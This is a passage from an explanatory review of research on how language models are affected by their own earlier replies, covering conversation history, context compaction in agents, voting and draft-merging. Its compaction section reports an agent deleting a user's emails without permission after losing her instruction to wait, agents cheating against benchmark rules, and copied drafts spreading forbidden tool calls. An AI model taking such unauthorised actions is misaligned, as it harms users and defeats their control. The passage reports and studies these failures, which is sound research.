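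Nam and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but inserted wrong answers into the training conversations. They trained three small models on one set of questions and tested them on others, again with wrong answers in the context. The relative gain in accuracy over ordinary reinforcement learning was 43 per cent when the wrong answers appeared as the model's earlier replies, and 60 per cent when they came from the user. The gains varied a good deal. With earlier wrong replies in the context, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 47 to 65 per cent on social reasoning but didn't change on logical reasoning.

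One of the largest gains may come from a model learning to reject whatever answer it was shown. After three wrong replies, Gemma-2-2B scored 4.0 per cent on GPQA with ordinary training and 33.8 per cent with the new method. Before any training, it had scored only 13.6 per cent on the same questions without a wrong answer in the context. A model would score about a third by ruling out the option it had been shown and guessing among the other three. If Gemma learned to do this, it would do badly whenever the earlier answer was right.

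The training also did little to help models deal with their own mistakes. When Qwen3-4B answered GPQA questions up to three times with its previous answers in the context, it scored 54.0 per cent with or without the training. Nam and colleagues explain that resisting a misleading answer is a different ability from solving the problem, and that a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it cannot solve.

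## How much of a conversation to keep in the context

Developers of a chat system can't set a feedback weight in a prompt, but they can choose how much of its earlier output the model reads, which is the nearest substitute. Keeping every reply gives the first pass the most influence, and removing them all is like searching with only the original query. The standard practice is to keep everything until it no longer fits in the context.

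### Real conversations with less history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested that practice on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. They took 200 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and 150 from ShareLM, which gathers people's chats with several systems. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered the users' messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared each answer with the one the same model gave with the full history, and picked a winner on quality and on staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

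The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history as with all of it. "About as well" means that a model did not do significantly worse with less history, or that the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most ten percentage points. This is a lenient standard.

| What the model reads besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
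| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries worked best and often beat the full history. They also shortened the models' answers by about a quarter, because a model given a long earlier reply tended to go over it again. In one conversation about a training algorithm, a model with the full history mostly answered the previous question again, while the same model with summaries answered the new one. Summaries and the last exchange each used roughly an eighth of the context.

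So little history is enough partly because many messages don't depend on it. GPT-5 classified 36.4 per cent of the later messages as new requests that a model could answer on their own. Another 30.5 per cent gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often answer from the user's messages alone. The remaining third referred back without saying what to change, and some of those, such as "The second one is not working", make no sense without the reply that contained the list.

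The replies in the main test came from the original logs, however, so an 8-billion-parameter model was often given replies by GPT-4 rather than its own. When each model was given its own replies instead, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better with all replies removed than with all of them kept. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history. For the first two models, replies from stronger systems seem to have been more worth keeping than their own.

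### Context pollution and the filler test

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for mistakes and habits that spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. In one conversation, a user who had code for UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a distance setting from the UMAP code. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code.

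To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine GPT-5.2's replies in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3 per cent), across 59 conversations. In 39 of those turns GPT-5.2 followed an earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction, in 30 it wrongly reused code, and in 27 it repeated a false fact.

Long inputs can make a model less accurate regardless of their content, so length alone might have caused these errors. To check, the researchers replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or random Python code, for the 96 turns in those three categories. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Haiku flagged none of the 96 new answers.

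This is good evidence against length as the explanation, but part of the drop would have happened anyway. The researchers chose these turns because Haiku had flagged them, and some flags were probably mistakes by Haiku or unlucky samples from GPT-5.2. Both would tend to disappear on a second try even with the same history (regression to the mean). But if the flags had been pure chance, a second round at the original rate would still have flagged about 13 of the 96, so chance alone doesn't explain a count of zero.

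The definition of pollution explains more of it. A model can't repeat a false fact from an earlier reply once that reply has been replaced with an encyclopedia entry about something else, so Haiku had almost nothing to flag. The new answers could have been worse in other ways and still counted as clean. Having GPT-5.2 answer the same turns again with the original history would have shown how many flags remained, and scoring both sets of answers for correctness would have shown whether removing the replies helped.

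### A rule for omitting replies

Since earlier replies help on some turns and hurt on others, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability P that GPT-5 would prefer the answer written with the full history. It used the length of the conversation, the type of message, and embeddings of the message and the history. The system keeps the earlier replies if

P − c · (length of the earlier replies / average length) ≥ τ

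where c is the price put on extra text and τ is a threshold. With c at 0.1 and τ at 0.3, a turn with a P of 0.45 keeps replies of average length (0.35) but loses them if they are twice as long (0.25).

With GPT-5.2, the rule kept over 99 per cent of the performance of the full history while using 87 per cent of the tokens. The summaries cut the context by far more. The classifier was also weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and none of its features was statistically significant. Much of the result may therefore come from the many turns on which omitting replies makes no difference, and a rule that omitted them at random might do nearly as well.

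### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Earlier replies should do the most harm when the model wrote them before it knew what the user wanted. Laban and Hayashi (2025) created this situation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the last message then has to change its answer to five to account for the melting.

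The study covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten runs of each instruction. Scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it came whole. Listing all the pieces in one message kept 95 per cent of the original score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. The test also favoured the models because they could make several attempts in a conversation, which ended as soon as one was right.

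The models became less consistent more than they became less able to solve the problems. Their best runs, measured by the 90th percentile, were 16 per cent worse, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles for the same instruction more than doubled.

Early guesses seem to be one cause. On code and maths, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi explain that models fill in missing details with assumptions, then rely too heavily on the answers based on those assumptions. But the timing was not randomized, and the problems on which models guess early may be harder for other reasons.

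They also tried repeating the user's information, either once at the end or in every message. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces listed in one message | One piece per message | Pieces repeated at the end | Pieces repeated every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

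Repeating everything in the final message recovers about half of the loss. That message contains the same information as the single list, but the scores are still 14 and 18 points lower. The only difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers.

If those answers are the cause, removing them should help. Huang and colleagues tried this on 103 of the maths problems, and accuracy partly recovered. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on all six tasks with newer models, replaying 2,973 finished conversations with the same user messages but with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating the placeholder to match the length of the original replies gave almost the same gain as using it once (6.8 points compared with 6.9). This test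 is a better control for length than counting flags because it scored the final answers.

The gain is small, though. Across the five models, receiving the instruction in pieces lowered scores by 18.6 points on average, from 13.7 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 22.4 (Qwen3-14B), and removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of that. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the user's information being scattered over several messages. The effect of removing replies also varied widely. It raised scores by 22 points on tasks that call software functions but lowered them by 13 on programming, where an earlier reply may contain code the model needs. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points overall.

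On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit rescued 303 of 595 failed conversations and spoiled 195 of 1,329 successful ones. Some of the failures would have become successes on a rerun even without the edit, so the edit can't be credited with the full 51 per cent rescue rate. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 selected edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. The net rise in accuracy, from 69 to 75 per cent, is more reliable.

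They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Just under a third of the replacements improved the final score, more than half changed nothing, and about a tenth made it worse. Whether the reply was recent or old made almost no difference, so keeping only the latest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. Training can prevent much of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer instructions spread across a conversation as they would answer the same instructions in one message. The models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their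 single-message performance.

When a conversation goes wrong, Laban and Hayashi recommend that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then start a new conversation with the result. This keeps the user's information and discards the model's guesses, provided the model doesn't include its own assumptions in the consolidated version.

### Compaction in long-running agents

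An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The software that runs the agent then usually has the model summarise its work, deletes the history and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, typically removes 90 to 99 per cent of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). Anything the summary omits is no longer available to the model.

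The one-sentence summaries in the chat experiment left every user message in place. Compaction often replaces user messages too, so the model's own account of the task becomes its only record of it. The search equivalent is a relevance model without RM3's added step of mixing the original query back in.

How compaction affects an agent's success depends on what the agent can look up again. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long jobs, such as reproducing a research paper's experiments or rebuilding a program from scratch, and triggered compaction at various thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context 15 times or more in an average run at the lowest one. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 38 per cent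 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 60 per cent at 260,000 tokens and above. Each threshold had only two runs per task, so the test could have missed small effects.

These agents kept their work in files, which they could reread after each compaction. Agents that work through a series of app commands have less to reread. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld and found that it completed 84.1 per cent of tasks with its full history, 76.8 per cent with summaries, and 53.2 per cent when the system dropped the oldest text. The full histories peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, which a current model can easily read, so the experiment shows how much compaction can lower the completion rate but not how often an agent would need it.

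The results also depend on which model writes the summary. When the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries in Salle and colleagues' experiment, Opus did as well as before on the research papers, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 59 to 43 per cent. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not improve the results.

### Rules that disappear

A successful run can still break the user's rules. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

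Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with GPT-OSS-120B. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the violations to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also restated the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, so some of the harm may have come from what the summary added.

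Salle and colleagues tracked whether three rules against cheating survived repeated compactions: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. Models ranged from 0.5 missing rules per summary for Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the rise in omissions may reflect these differences between models, because the later averages come mostly from models that compact often. The missing rules did not cause the observed cheating, which began before the first compaction.

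Estimates of how many instructions survive summarisation vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summarisers kept 17 per cent of the rules on average, while Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent of instructions survived in 44 real coding sessions. The low figure comes mostly from open-weight models that summarised 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated material with one rule at the very start. The real sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and many of the instructions described the product itself. Summaries lost 6 per cent of those, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from the files what it is building, but they seldom record what the user has forbidden.

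### Plans that the summary adds

Compaction can also put new errors into the context. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The resulting summary mixes results the agent has observed with plans the summarising model has just written, without marking which is which.

Min and Chen then checked 26,881 entries from OpenClaw's summaries against the outputs of the apps and the previous summary. They found no support in either source for 3 per cent of the names and other identifiers, 21 per cent of the decisions and 68 per cent of the to-do items. The last figure overstates the errors because the user's request did not count as a source, so a sensible next step that followed directly from it could still be counted as unsupported.

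In 29 of the 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary, and 25 of those entries were either unsupported or contradicted by the outputs. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. But successful runs presumably follow summary entries too, so these 29 cases don't show how much following one raises the risk of failure.

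These invented plans follow a different pattern from lost rules. Only a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, but the model made up new ones, so each new summary still contained about four. Cleaning the summary once is therefore not enough. Min and Chen had a second model check every summary and delete unsupported entries without rewriting the rest. This raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent.

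### What developers recommend

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Compaction* recommends automatic compaction for long conversations and agents. According to the company's *Compaction overview*, compaction is useful both because a conversation can run out of room and because replies get worse as it grows. Agents commonly compact at 90 to 95 per cent of the context window, and Inspect, the UK AISI's testing software, does so at 90 per cent by default.

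A fixed trigger can interrupt the model in the middle of a problem. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research task in which a scheduled summary erased four facts the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess. Anthropic also lets a developer's code choose when to summarize, such as after every few finished items. A less drastic option in Anthropic's *Context editing* is to delete only old tool results, which would keep the user's instructions.

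Developers can also write their own instructions for the summary, but AWS's *Compaction* warns that these completely replace the default prompt, so they have to cover everything worth keeping. Explicitly requesting any constraints that should persist doesn't guarantee that the summary will include them. Salle and colleagues used a prompt that did this in their experiment, and the summaries still omitted the constraints.

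Keeping the user's rules separate from the summary is more reliable. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any lasting rules into a list, and attach the list after each compaction. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the rules. Given a choice between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, the answering model chose correctly 93 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 per cent when it had only the summary. However, the method as described never removes rules from the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws could stay in force.

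## Using several drafts, repeated rounds and outside checks

A search engine can run in a loop, using each set of results to find the next, just as an agent can write each summary from the previous one. Twenty years ago, researchers were already looking for ways to stop such loops from drifting.

### Repeating the search

Kurland, Lee and Domshlak (2005), in *Better than the Real Thing?*, replaced the query altogether after the first search. The top documents became "pseudo-queries", and the system looked for documents that matched them. The best of those became the pseudo-queries for the next round. In one version, a document earned credit for every pseudo-query it matched well:

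score(d) = Σ w(q) · m(d, q)

Here w(q) is the score of pseudo-query q from the previous round, and m(d, q) measures how well document d matches q compared with q's other top matches. The geologist's ore report could rank highly this way because it resembles several good documents about copper mining. But a travel page in the first results also becomes a pseudo-query and brings in more travel pages.

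Most of the guards that Kurland and colleagues tried bring the original query back. The most successful one does so after the last round:

final score = λ · score(d) + (1 − λ) · (match with the original query)

This resembles RM3, except that it mixes two scores for each document instead of two sets of words. The table gives average precision on a 100-point scale.

| Method | AP news, 1989 | AP news, 1988–89 | LA Times and Federal Register |
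|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the original query | 20.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| Repeated search, no guard | 22.8 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| Repeated search, only top results kept each round | 19.7 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| Repeated search, original query mixed in at the end | 24.5 | 30.3 | 23.0 |

Discarding low-ranked documents after each round made the results worse, probably because that step never compares anything with the original query. The method worked best with few rounds when it had no guard, and with more rounds when it had one. Kurland and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best scores on these same queries, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

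A system can also drift by running many queries at once. V, Rathee and Anand (2026), in *When More Reformulations Hurt*, tested GenQR, which has a language model rephrase the query in several ways. Recall in the top 100 results fell as they increased the number of rephrasings from 3 to 50, and with 50 it was lower than with the original query alone.

Their own system, ReformIR, learns which versions to trust:

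1. A language model writes several versions of the query, usually five. BM25 retrieves up to 100 documents for each version and for the original, and all of these go into one pool.
2. The system gives each document a list of scores, one for each version, one for the original query and one for an RM3 expansion.
3. It estimates each document's relevance as a weighted sum of those scores, starting with random weights.
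4. It sends a small batch of the documents with the highest estimates to the reranker MonoT5, which scores them against the original query.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the estimates fit MonoT5's scores better, then returns to step 4 until MonoT5 has scored 50 or 100 documents.

If one version of the query "copper mine" is about skiing at Copper Mountain, MonoT5 will give low scores to the documents it checks from that version's results. The version's weight then falls, and the rest of its documents move down the list without MonoT5 scoring them.

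On TREC's 2021 web questions, recall in the top 100 was 33.1 per cent with the original query, 31.8 with GenQR and 40.3 with both GenQR and ReformIR. ReformIR also raised Query2doc's recall from 42.0 to 48.1 per cent. On the 2019 questions, Query2doc with ReformIR reached 63.9 per cent, compared with 59.9 when MonoT5 scored every document in the collection. MonoT5 sometimes ranks irrelevant documents highly, and a well-chosen pool gives it fewer chances to do so. The 2019 result is less certain than the others because V and colleagues tuned their settings on those questions.

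### Voting, refining and merging

One way to use extra attempts at a question is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers many times independently and the system returns the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early result in which majority voting raised accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 points.

In Self-Refine, the model writes one answer, comments on it and rewrites it, often for several rounds. One version of the prompts in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) asks for feedback "that suggests a clear improvement". This wording implies that the answer needs improving, which is a risk when the answer is already right.

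Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, combined the two approaches. Their method, RSA, starts with 16 independent solutions. To write each solution in the next round, the model reads four random current ones and tries to produce a better one. After ten rounds, the system returns one of the final 16 at random. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, in per cent. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

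| Method | Answers written per question | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Programming | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Self-Refine | 10 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority voting | 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| RSA | 160 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

Self-Refine generated one-sixteenth as many answers as RSA, so the table doesn't show which is better for the same money. Voting and RSA generated the same number, but the model had to read four solutions before writing most of RSA's answers. Voting has no programming score because two programs are rarely identical.

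Self-Refine helped on all four tests, but in *Contextual Drag*, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it reread its answers. Accuracy can rise or fall with repeated rounds, depending on whether a model starts below or above the level its accuracy eventually settles at.

RSA also works with stronger models. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent.

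Reading whole drafts takes up a lot of context. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR) that condenses them first. The model writes several drafts in parallel, the system reduces them to a short text, either a summary or a few selected drafts, and the model writes the next drafts from that text. A typical run has rounds of 16, 8 and 4 drafts, followed by one final answer.

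With o3-mini on AIME 2024, one long attempt scored 76.9 per cent, repeated refinement 81.5 and PDR 86.7. This comparison counts only the tokens on the path to the final answer, because drafts written in parallel don't add to the user's wait. When Madaan and colleagues counted every token, PDR's accuracy advantage over refinement nearly disappeared. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 442,000 tokens in total, refinement scored 90.4 per cent and PDR 90.6. PDR still took less time, because its longest path was only 172,000 tokens.

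### When merging helps

Merging drafts seems mainly to spread right answers that are already among them, which would limit how much it can improve accuracy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), two small Qwen models merged their drafts over several rounds, and their accuracy never exceeded the proportion of problems for which at least one of the first four drafts was right. When the first round used more random sampling, the average draft was about as accurate as before, but at least one draft was more likely to be right, and the merged answers improved.

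Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested how the result of merging drafts depends on the drafts themselves. Qwen3-4B either read four drafts of a competition maths problem before answering, or solved the problem again without seeing them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Right drafts out of four | Answer after reading the drafts | Fresh answer | Majority vote |
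|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

If all the drafts are wrong, the model would do better to start again. If at least two are right, voting does at least as well as merging and requires no extra computation. Merging has its clearest advantage over voting when only one draft is right, although its lead over a fresh answer in that case was not statistically significant. In actual use, however, the number of correct drafts is unknown.

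Wrong drafts may lower accuracy partly because the model does less reasoning after reading them. It wrote an average of 1,737 tokens after reading four wrong drafts, compared with 8,310 when it answered without drafts. Drafts of unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by about 16 points, so a draft can do harm even if it contains no plausible mistake about the problem.

The quality of the drafts may matter more than their number. In Kim (2026), *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, a model answered 200 factual questions either directly or after reading answers from three other models. The study used a weaker group of three and a stronger group, which was also allowed to reason at greater length.

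| Answers shown | Accuracy with the weaker group (%) | Accuracy with the stronger group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| One | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| The same one three times | 38.8 | 58.7 |
| Three separate answers | 41.5 | 62.0 |

Using three answers from the weaker group gave worse results than using none. With the stronger group, a single answer provided more than half of the gain. Repetition again acted like a higher feedback weight, making weak answers more harmful and strong ones more useful.

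Larger pools can also make merging worse. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, ran RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on 131 programming problems. Increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 128 lowered final accuracy by six points and used about 16 times as much computation. On one problem, 5.8 per cent of the first solutions tried to call a tool that the test didn't allow, and by the last round 40 per cent did, because the model kept copying these calls from the drafts it read.

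### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, and each answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.002. So when the five answers agree, they are right 99 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that on half of all questions, the model interprets the question in one particular way and gives the same answer every time. On those questions, the five answers always agree and are right 70 per cent of the time. Over all questions, the chance that unanimous answers are right is

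(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.168) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.168 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.002) = 0.74

Unanimity now raises the chance of being right only from 70 to 74 per cent. With 20 unanimous answers instead of five, the chance falls back to 70 per cent. Twenty independent answers would almost never all agree, so unanimity among that many is a sign that the answers share a cause.

A common formula, which Nitarach (2026) gives in *Model Capability Dominates*, expresses this as a number of effective votes:

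effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of answers, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and adding more answers can't raise that above 3.3.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The most capable judges had an average error correlation of 0.56, even though they came from different companies. With that correlation, ten judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

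*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. But when several models were wrong, on average 87 per cent of those models chose the same wrong option. The comparison with the best model is unfair in one respect, because nobody could be sure which model was best before marking the test.

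Voting can also raise average accuracy while making results worse on most questions, as feedback sometimes does in search. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting raised average accuracy over a single answer from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 and 66 per cent of the questions, respectively. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, a large vote will almost always produce the wrong answer.

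Auto-CoT limited shared errors by taking its examples from different clusters of questions. Nitarach applied a similar idea to drafts, asking GPT-OSS-120B to use different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. On 50 olympiad problems, three mixtures of strategies scored 40, 40 and 38. The ordinary prompt averaged 39.3 over 21 runs, and its scores varied between runs by more than these differences. Any benefit from making errors more independent was too small to detect.

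### Checks from inside and outside the model

Even the strongest models often solve more tasks when given several attempts, but a system has to recognise the successful attempt to benefit. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, allowing five attempts instead of one raises GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 13.0 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 20.9, if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds.

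One way is to have the model judge its own drafts. SCORPIO, which Buvanesh and colleagues propose, puts the drafts into random groups of four, has the model score the drafts in each group together, repeats this with new groups and averages the scores. When they added it to RSA and kept only the better half of the drafts after each round, larger pools helped instead of hurting. On the problem with the forbidden tool calls, accuracy rose from 40 to 87 per cent.

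Repeated judging has a limit, though. Let p be the chance that the judge ranks a certain wrong draft above a certain right one. This can be split into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

Buvanesh and colleagues call the first part squared bias and the second variance. If the judge gets a pair wrong 40 per cent of the time, averaging many scores will usually put the right draft ahead, but at 60 per cent, averaging makes the mistake almost certain. More judging removes the variance and leaves the bias, which they estimate would make up 91 to 99 per cent of the remaining error. When SCORPIO chose among eight attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the success rate levelled off nine points below the rate at which at least one attempt succeeded.

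A check from outside the model can catch errors that the model keeps missing. A test suite runs the program, a proof checker verifies each step, a search result supplies a document, and a person knows what they meant to ask. Like the user in relevance feedback, such a check supplies a judgement that doesn't come from the first pass. Pseudo-relevance feedback leaves that judgement out. Drafts that pass correspond to the relevant documents, R, in Rocchio's formula, and drafts that fail correspond to the nonrelevant documents, N.

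Checking an answer against a document or with a person adds evidence that the prompt did not contain. A proof checker adds computation that doesn't repeat the model's mistakes. It adds no new evidence, because a proof's validity depends only on what is written in it, and it can't check whether the user wanted a proof of that statement.

The model that gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time is almost always wrong after voting, but a perfect checker gives it a 97 per cent chance of success with ten drafts, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. An imperfect checker is less useful on hard problems. For example, a test suite might pass every right program and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 30 per cent of drafts are right, a program that passes has an 81 per cent chance of being right. If only 1 per cent are right, the chance is 9 per cent, and writing more drafts until one passes does not raise it.

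Madaan and colleagues simulated a perfect judge by using the known answers to choose which drafts PDR carried forward. Accuracy rose when they kept only correct drafts and fell sharply when they kept only incorrect ones, more so for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the rise is expected, since a correct draft already contains the answer.

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier successes had depended on this kind of help. Those experiments used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. Without those answers, the models' accuracy fell, as in the GPT-4 result that Reitich analysed.

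Researchers have since trained models to improve on their own first answers. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team described one method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. After training, its models did better on their second attempts at maths and programming problems than on their first. Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model further on PDR, which raised its score with that method from 75.8 to 80.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 65.8 to 70.4 per cent on AIME 2025. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to merge drafts after reading only the last part of each, which keeps its input short.

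Ordinary training doesn't reliably teach a model to merge drafts. When Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to solve problems directly, it did worse with RSA than the original model on four of five tests. When they also trained it to merge drafts, it did better than the original on four of the five. In both this experiment and the PDR one, the rewards came from checking answers to the training problems, so the outside check happened during training, before anyone used the model.

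Other systems use an outside evaluator throughout the run. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and high-scoring programs go into later prompts. This works only for problems whose results a computer can score.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. RSA's accuracy rose over its ten rounds on nearly every test, but on one set of puzzles it declined after the fifth. *ODSA* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule gives easy problems as many rounds as hard ones, and has a language model direct the process instead.

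Many systems stop generating answers when enough of them agree. Nitarach's competition system planned eight attempts and cancelled the rest once four had given the same answer. Bahuguna tested a rule of this kind with a system that drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if it had at least 75 per cent of the votes, and otherwise continued to a total of 64. The table compares this with always drawing 64.

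| Model | Accuracy, always 64 answers (%) | Accuracy with early stopping (%) | Average answers with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.9 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 45.6 |

The rule cut the number of answers generated by about a third, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not prevent voting from lowering accuracy on some questions, because agreement was a poor sign of a right answer. Even on the questions where each model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama.

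Another approach is to predict how hard a question is and set the number of answers to generate accordingly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one such method and cites evidence that accuracy can rise and then fall as a system adds votes. This can happen when some questions are easy and others are hard. A few votes are enough to get the easy questions right, and further votes mostly make wrong answers to the hard ones more likely.

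A system that revises one answer can save computation by stopping when the answer stops changing. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence of success, since models often repeat the same wrong program or solution. A better approach is to measure how often revision keeps correct answers and repairs wrong ones on a sample of similar questions, and to skip revision if accuracy is already above the level that repeated rounds would approach at those rates.

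With a reliable checker, the system can stop as soon as a draft passes. It still needs a maximum number of attempts, which depends on how often the model succeeds. If 30 per cent of independent drafts are right, seven attempts give a better than 90 per cent chance that at least one is right. If only 1 per cent are right, reaching 90 per cent takes 230 attempts. When no draft passes, the system can report failure to the user, whereas a majority vote always returns an answer.

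## Planted text and recycled machine text among the top results

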